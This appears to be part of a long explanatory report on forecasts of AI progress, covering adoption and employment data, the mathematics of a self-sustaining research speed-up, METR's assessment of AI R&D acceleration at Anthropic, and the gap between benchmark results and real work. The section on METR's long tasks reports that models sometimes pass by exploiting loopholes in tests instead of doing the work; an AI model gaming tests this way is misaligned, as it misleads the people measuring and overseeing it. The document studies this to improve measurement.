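People who expect faster change disagree with the slower view most over self-improvement. *Lab vs. Life* notes that in *AI 2027* a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on repeated feedback between research and real-world use. An AI company can use its own systems for AI research immediately, without waiting for hospitals or regulators. If that is enough to keep AI improving, slow adoption elsewhere will not delay superintelligence, and most of the economy will have changed little when it arrives.

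The comparison with electricity also has a weakness. Factory owners had to work out the new layout themselves, but AI as capable as the rapid scenario describes could design the reorganisation, train the staff, or run a new firm that competes with the old one. That help would shorten the 40 years by an unknown amount, since new firms would still need customers, licences and sometimes buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor concede only that instant access over the internet has probably made adoption slightly faster.

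Other critics object to the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and argues that people must acknowledge how different AI may be from earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan described chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. An AI that could make those decisions would come close to many definitions of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that they never used "normal" to mean "mundane", and that people and governments can choose how much authority to give such systems. Their disagreement with *AI 2027* is therefore partly about what society should allow, which evidence about AI's capability can't settle.

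### Adoption and employment so far

Many people use AI, but it still assists with only a small part of their work. In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan put use at 40% of US adults but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Experts in the LEAP survey expect AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, at least five times as much. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than slow adoption would suggest, but at about $100 billion a year it is only about a thousandth of world output.

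Usage figures can also overstate how much people rely on AI. In an American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, most US doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Company results are hard to interpret. About half of the people who use Walmart's app have tried its AI assistant, and according to Observer (2026) their average order is 35% larger than other customers'. Some of that gap may exist because people planning a large order are more likely to want help. Walmart also tried OpenAI's checkout service, with underwhelming results.

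Layoffs are also hard to attribute to AI. The payments company Block cut 40% of its staff, and its chief financial officer called reductions driven by AI inevitable. Narayanan and his colleagues examined layoffs of software engineers that companies had blamed on AI. In each case, the company was under financial pressure, which gave it a reason to cut staff regardless of AI.

Young workers are the most likely to feel an early effect, because AI is best at the structured tasks that firms give to junior staff. Figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited in the same Observer article, put unemployment among recent US graduates at 5.7% in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. Underemployment, the share of graduates in jobs that don't usually require a degree, was 42.5%, its highest since 2020. These figures fit the idea that AI is replacing entry-level work, but they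 would look much the same if firms had slowed their hiring for other reasons. To tell which is happening, researchers have to compare young workers in jobs that AI can do with young workers in other jobs, and with older colleagues in the same occupation.

### Why low adoption says little about capability

Adoption can change greatly while capability stays the same. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day, even though people had been able to choose one all along. With GPT-5, OpenAI added software that automatically chooses when to use such a model, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use rose dramatically.

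A year or two of slow adoption is weak evidence that AI can't do the work, because firms are slow to adopt it either way. Ten years of slow adoption would be stronger evidence. For example, someone might think there is a 50% chance that a new AI matches experts in some profession. To use invented numbers, they might expect low adoption after one year with 90% probability if the AI matches experts and 98% if it doesn't. Seeing low adoption should then lower their estimate only from 50% to 48%. For low adoption after ten years, the probabilities might be 20% and 90%, and seeing it should lower the estimate from 50% to 18%.

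Slow adoption is still some evidence of AI's limits. Narayanan suggests that companies that try AI with little success may know about practical limits that its developers have missed. A firm that abandons an agent after months of testing because it keeps making expensive mistakes has learned something about its capability, unlike a firm that never tried one or whose insurer forbids it.

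## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The fastest forecasts for 2030 depend on how much AI companies' models help with the companies' own research. Those forecasts can come true only if that help grows faster than the research gets harder.

### When the speed-up sustains itself

A company's software here means its training methods and everything else that determines how much capability it gets from a given set of chips. Suppose each doubling in the quality of that software improves the company's AI enough to multiply its research output by a. Suppose also that the next doubling takes d times as much research, because researchers have used up the easier ideas. If one doubling takes T months, the next takes T × d/a, the one after that T × (d/a)², and so on.

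Progress therefore accelerates if a is greater than d and slows down if a is smaller. This table shows both cases for a company whose staff and chips never increase. The numbers are invented: the first doubling takes six months, and d = 1.5.

| Doubling | Months with no help from AI (a = 1) | Months with weak help (a = 1.2) | Months with strong help (a = 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
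| Second | 9 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Third | 13.5 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| Fourth | 20.3 | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Fifth | 30.4 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| All five | 79.1 | 49.2 | 21.5 |

With strong help, even an endless series of doublings would take only 36 months. That can't happen, so at some point a must fall or d must rise, but the formula doesn't predict when. With weak help, AI saves the company two and a half years over five doublings, yet each doubling still takes longer than the last. Evidence that AI is speeding up research therefore doesn't show that the speed-up will keep growing.

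Real companies also hire people and buy chips, and this changes the weak case. One can measure the strength of the loop as r = log a / log d, which equals 1 when AI's extra help exactly offsets the extra difficulty. Suppose that growth in staff and chips would by itself produce one unit of progress a year. That progress improves the AI, which adds another r units. Those improve it again, which adds r², and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is:

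1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

With weak help, r is 0.45, so progress eventually settles at about 1.8 times its original pace. With strong help, r is 1.45 and the sum has no limit, so progress keeps accelerating even if the company stops buying chips. Forecasters call this a software-only singularity.

A company that measures a speed-up of 1.8 today could be in either position. It would learn more by tracking the speed-up, but only after some time, because the speed-up from a weak loop also rises before it levels off. The loop's strength, r, should also rise as companies automate more of the work, because AI that only writes code contributes less than AI that also chooses the experiments.

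### Why automated researchers still need chips

Researchers have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so some tests have to use large models, which is expensive.

How much a shortage of chips would hold back automated researchers depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments. Here are two simple possibilities, with labour and compute both starting at 1:

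- Mild bottleneck: research output = √(labour × compute)
- Severe bottleneck: research output = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

| Research labour, with compute unchanged | Output with a mild bottleneck | Output with a severe bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 32 | Just under 2 |

If the bottleneck is mild, the loop might sustain itself, but if it is severe, the company can't more than double its output without more chips, however many automated researchers it has. If each doubling of software also doubles the amount of automated labour, a is about 1.4, which is not quite enough when d is 1.5. If better software also halves the compute that an experiment needs, a rises to 2 and progress accelerates. But companies want to test their methods on ever larger models, which could use up that saving.

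METR's researchers began their study as sceptics. They wrote that a marked acceleration at an AI company would be surprising, because research gets harder and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would probably have to increase remarkably. The study nevertheless convinced most of the team that such an acceleration had happened.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

That study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

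Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, headcount, training compute, code volume, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. Two of Anthropic's own specialists in measuring acceleration collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. METR could hardly have understood the data without them, but their role made the study less independent than an audit by outsiders alone.

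The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
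| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made about two years' progress in one year, at 1.9 times the old rate. The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not uncertainty about the method. The range across methods is more worrying, because a figure of 1.1 would mean almost no speedup.

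METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case a comparison across companies could understate its progress.

The case for acceleration also depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the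 rate of progress. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's use of compute did grow, but it had been growing all along. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

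METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share must have grown during the year. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and that fully autonomous contributions mattered less, though there were some signs that this would soon change.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. If METR is right, Anthropic isn't facing the severe bottleneck described above. But METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

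It also lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. Some growth rates had risen further shortly before the study ended, and AECI has sometimes understated practical gains. On the other hand, AECI mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

### The missing evidence and Anthropic's threshold

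Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR reports that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose that material was missing and which conclusions depended on it.

Anthropic says the redacted details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

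His reason for the redactions is plausible, since a list of what made Anthropic faster would be valuable to a competitor. The reason is also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calls the lack of transparency irresponsible and contrasts it with the detailed figures OpenAI has published on its own use of AI. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report.

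Mowshowitz also thinks METR is hinting that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may, but METR warns that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to fit it together. It is safest to treat the 80% as the informed opinion of people who saw the data, and to give it less weight than a result others could reproduce.

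Part of the dispute concerns a threshold Anthropic set for itself, the point at which AI doubles the pace of the company's research progress. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by then. In a public risk report in August, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than a factor of two.

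The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold.

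The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the estimates run from 1.3 to 3. A company that waits for clear proof that it has passed such a threshold will probably find out late. Anthropic would have been more accurate to tell the public in August that the figure was about 2.

### How a doubling becomes a 1.7-fold speed-up

To estimate how fast progress would be if only AI had changed, Lifland and colleagues combined METR's estimate of the total acceleration with its guess about AI's share and got 1.7 times the old rate. One can reproduce the figure by taking 80% of the increase. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives a pace of 1.72. Starting from METR's rounder figure of 2 and treating the causes as factors that multiply gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.

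The result moves a great deal with the inputs. The next table repeats the first calculation with other values that METR's uncertainty allows.

| Total acceleration | Speed-up due to AI, if AI's share is 50% | Speed-up due to AI, if AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

Lifland and colleagues also point out that a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires far more than staff who work 1.7 times as fast. Suppose half of AI's progress comes from better software and half from more compute. Software would then have to improve 2.4 times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. With the mild bottleneck described earlier, this would take nearly six times as much research labour. With the severe one, overall progress could not exceed 1.5 times its old pace, so either the bottleneck is milder than that or 1.7 is too high.

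We can't tell from the speed-up of 1.7 alone whether the loop sustains itself. If a weak loop had settled at that level, r would be only about 0.4, and the loop would have to become about two and a half times as strong to run away. But nothing suggests that it has settled. Lifland and colleagues use a speed-up of 1.2 for May 2026, which means that AI's contribution more than tripled in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. They infer that each additional point of capability now increases research speed by more than it used to.

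This is the best evidence for a strong loop, though it consists of two uncertain estimates. Some of the forecasts built on it also assume that the loop is strong. For example, a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, predicts superintelligence in around a year, but only if a software-only singularity occurs. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier because of these results.

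### Other explanations for the acceleration

Naam accepts that Anthropic sped up but attributes much of this to the company catching up. Todd had raised the same possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when Claude Mythos appeared to be ahead of the trend. He also considered whether the result was a fluke, since one model can't establish a trend, or came from an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large.

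METR's later work makes both the fluke and the large training run less convincing as explanations for a whole year of faster progress. Anthropic catching up with its rivals remains a serious possibility, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers fits it well. If that is the explanation, Anthropic's growth should slow again once it has drawn level. Rodriguez describes the three internal models as better than any the public has seen, so the slowdown should already have started, unless rivals have better unreleased models.

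According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, while AI's contribution remains an open question. This conflicts with METR's conclusion less than it seems to, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data.

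Spending on AI agents is harder to classify. If Anthropic pays for ten times as many agents to do research, an economist could count the cost as an additional input, and METR could count the results as AI speeding up research. Both would be correct. A forecast depends on whether the agents produce enough to justify buying more of them.

The shift to reasoning models, which reason before answering, could also have sped up AI progress. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined, including its own index and METR's time horizon. The best fit used separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures about as well.

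Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, in the middle of METR's baseline period. Slower growth before then would lower the baseline and make the next year look faster. This could account for part of the 1.9, but it doesn't explain why growth increased again a year after reasoning models arrived.

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes the company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. He wrote this in an essay arguing that companies should agree on a limit to capability until they can monitor their models better, and playing down automation did not help that argument. He thinks AI could help find improvements in pretraining as early as 2027.

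Pachocki and METR could both be right, because they are describing different companies. If so, AI's 80% share of the acceleration at Anthropic doesn't hold across the whole industry, and a forecast that assumes it does will overestimate the pace of progress.

### What the companies measure themselves

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that the model does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

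However, the share of tasks that AI does is not a measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI takes over a quarter of the work but people still do the steps that the rest has to wait for, research may not get much faster. The share can also rise because people give AI many small tasks that they would previously have skipped.

Anthropic also counts the code its contributors merge, which in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times as much per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what this increase implies for a researcher's total output. In every model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled it. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, the true increase is far smaller. Others at METR disagree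 with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

The highest figures come from informal Slack polls at Anthropic, in which employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If there is a mild bottleneck and half of progress comes from software, a 12-fold gain would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's main estimate, but many other poll answers would be too.

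METR (2026) had already criticised this kind of evidence in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, which found that a staff survey showed little about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. People's answers also depend on what they are asked to estimate. In METR's (2026) survey on AI use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents thought the increase in value had been 1.3 times in March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

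OpenAI defines its progress by the kind of research worker its AI can replace. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which works under human direction and does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The success rates it has published on tasks from its own researchers are much lower than benchmark results would suggest.

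Pachocki's essay also includes a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. Lower scores are better, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks new capabilities could appear at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones.

Such a score is hard to inflate with enthusiasm, unlike a poll. But it covers only pretraining, so a company could make its model much more capable through reinforcement learning without changing the score. Companies also use different data, so their scores can't be compared unless they agree on a common test.

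### The chance of a threefold acceleration

In 2025, before any of these figures existed, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on how much AI might speed up its own development. They surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

The survey defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have increased a millionfold, and it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that in two years.

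The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow that much faster, and expected any such acceleration to come mostly from improvements made after pretraining.

METR and the institute then asked how the forecasts would change if AI passed certain tests. They would change little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, whose problems take about a day, because many respondents already expected that by 2027. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' median would barely change, at 20.5%.

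The surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical. A sceptic can accept that AI will automate the research labour but expect limited chips or increasingly difficult problems to offset most of the gain.

They disagreed even more about the consequences. Respondents estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even when respondents assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Because there were so few respondents, and only one expert had a doctorate in computer science, the results mainly show where informed people disagreed.

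Anthropic's 1.9 is not directly comparable with the survey's threshold. METR compared the company's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress may already have been faster than in 2018–2024, so the acceleration could be larger if measured against the earlier period. But the survey's definition requires the faster pace to last two years, and at Anthropic it had lasted one.

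## Whether benchmark results carry over to real work

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is based mainly on benchmark scores, and so are many forecasts of when AI will automate coding. Benchmark tasks are tidier than most paid work, and until September 2026 there was little detailed evidence of how much this mattered. OpenAI and Google have since published figures on how often AI completes the tasks their own staff give it. In that work, AI fails at much shorter tasks than METR's time horizons would suggest.

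### METR's time horizons since 2023

This table lists 50% time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. The estimates up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
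| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (confidence interval 5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on a new set of tasks |

The time horizon for GPT-5 is longer than the 2 hours 17 minutes METR first published because METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated many of the horizons.

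Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew about 180-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. In January, METR calculated doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both been using a doubling time of 5.5 months, but after the January release they shortened it to 4 and 4.5 months respectively.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme values. METR says this reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The doubling times from January were therefore slightly too short. Even a 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at the recent pace. The uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6 is much larger, since the top of its interval is 13 times the bottom, or about 15 months of progress.

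### Why the measure reached its ceiling

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR could say it was better than earlier models but not by how much. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artifact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

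METR has few tasks of eight hours or more, and had measured human times for only five of them. Adding more timed tasks would be expensive because METR has to hire skilled people for days at a time and can use only their successful attempts.

Because there are so few long tasks, the result also depends on how METR scores cheating. A model sometimes passes by exploiting a loophole in the test instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious ones and change scores where necessary. Suppose a model passes half of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, and the reviewers decide that a fifth of those passes were cheats. Its success rate drops to 40%, and if β in METR's curve is 1, its horizon drops from 16 hours to less than 11.

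Adding longer tasks would raise the benchmark's ceiling but wouldn't make the tasks more like ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists the differences that METR itself acknowledges. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for judgment. The AI doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

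METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that it did much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to a note about SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. According to the note's title, many of the AI-written fixes that pass the benchmark's tests "would not be merged" into the project.

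Witkin's conclusion that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers goes too far, because a measure can be badly wrong about the level of a capability and still be right about its growth. A scale that always reads ten kilos too high, for example, can still measure weight loss correctly. When METR looked at other fields, it found very different horizons but similar exponential growth. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that the trend has flaws but still consider it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. For their purpose, the main question is whether performance on real work rises at the same rate as performance on METR's tasks.

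### METR's harder tasks of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

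The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The table above shows a similar pace. The horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, which is 1.7 doublings, or one every four months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The continued growth makes it less likely that the fast growth of early 2026 was an artifact.

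AI did much worse where the work required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain the contrast, because it is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where it can take months to learn whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

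Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so these failures matter for forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher. They matter less for forecasts of an automated coder, because people could still make such decisions.

### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

Companies' records of their own AI use cover the messy work that benchmarks leave out. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) showed how often coding agents had succeeded at tasks from the company's researchers. Its method differed from METR's at every step:

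| | METR's benchmark | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tasks | METR | OpenAI's research staff, in the course of their work |
| Where the human times came from | Mostly from timing skilled people | An estimate for each task |
| Who judged success | Automatic tests, with people reviewing suspected cheating | An AI agent that classified the outcomes |

OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably makes the agents look more capable than they are, because outcomes are hardest to establish for work that depends on judgment, where METR found AI weakest. A human also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

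OpenAI published a second post in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), with newer data on how often agents succeed without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success varied greatly with the kind of work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. Task length may explain part of the spread, since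 answering a question is usually quicker than building a system. Still, the low figures are for software engineering, the field that METR's benchmark covers best.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, but it covers only a single period. It can help show the size of the gap between benchmarks and real work, but not whether the gap is growing.

Naam used both companies' data to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

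For comparison, Naam estimated what METR's benchmark would show for current models, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). His estimates were roughly nine hours, 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI, and six hours, 41 times as long as the one at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks more than 100-fold. Naam concludes that such charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

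The extrapolation accounts for only part of the gap. The last 80% horizon on Naam's version of METR's chart, for Claude Mythos Preview, is 4 hours, which is still 15 times as long as 16 minutes.

### What could explain the size of the gap

METR and OpenAI may measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are for such experts, a task it lists at 16 minutes could take METR's workers 160 minutes. This would shrink the gap with the extrapolated horizon from 33-fold to about 3-fold, and the gap with the last measured horizon from 15-fold to 1.5-fold.

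However, OpenAI describes its figure only as the estimated time "a human" would take. If its estimates assume a capable engineer who doesn't know the code, they already resemble METR's times and need no correction. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by timing its own researchers on a sample of the tasks.

Vague instructions could also have a large effect, especially at 80% success. Suppose 15% of requests are so unclear that no AI could complete them without asking a question. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an AI would have to complete 94% of the clear ones (0.80/0.85). With METR's curve and β = 1, an AI completes 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, and 94% of tasks a sixteenth as long. The unclear requests would therefore make its 80% horizon appear only a quarter as long. If 20% of requests were that unclear, the AI could never exceed 80% success, even on the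 shortest tasks.

Naam already adjusted the OpenAI figure for this, so it can't explain much of the remaining gap there unless his adjustment is too small. It may explain more of the gap at Google, where he reports no such adjustment.

The results also depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. Trying an agent takes little effort, so researchers may hand over difficult work even when success is unlikely. By October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers sometimes ran at least four agents at once, and a person with several agents can tolerate some failures. Alternatively, researchers may keep the hardest work for themselves because they don't trust the agents with it, which would make AI look better than it is.

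METR's tasks are also self-contained and come with everything the AI needs, but a request at work is often one step in a larger project. The person who made it may expect questions and a second draft. An agent that needs one clarification hasn't completed the task without help, but a colleague could ask the same question without it counting as a failure. A fairer comparison would include how often human engineers finish the same requests without asking questions.

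These differences could plausibly account for most of the gap, but only if the estimated times at OpenAI and Google refer to fast experts. Even then, the benchmark figures would mislead anyone who takes a nine-hour horizon to mean that an AI can take over a day of an expert's work, a reading METR has always rejected.

### Whether the gap is growing

A fixed gap between benchmark results and real work would delay the dates in the fast forecasts, but a growing gap would mean the trend doesn't carry over. Naam finds that the gap is growing. At 80% success, OpenAI's in-house horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

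OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The next table shows the results of fitting METR's curve to the two rates for each month. Two- to four-hour tasks are treated as 2.8 hours long and four- to eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours long, the geometric mean of each range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
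| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the implied 80% horizon grew by only about a third in seven months. On this reading, agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, and Naam's choice of the 80% horizon explains much of the slow growth he found.

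The 80% figures are fragile because they extend a curve from tasks that take hours to tasks that take minutes. If the October success rate on longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes an adjustment and this one doesn't.

Several explanations for the size of the gap can't explain slower growth. If experts are always ten times as fast as METR's workers, the in-house horizon will be a tenth as long but will double just as often. A constant share of hopeless requests would also shorten the horizon without changing how often it doubles.

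A rising share could slow growth considerably. If it rose from 10% to 18% as researchers gave agents vaguer assignments, the curve used above would put the 80% horizon at a fortieth of the 50% horizon, down from an eighth. The AI's 50% horizon on clear requests would then have to grow fivefold to keep the overall 80% horizon where it was.

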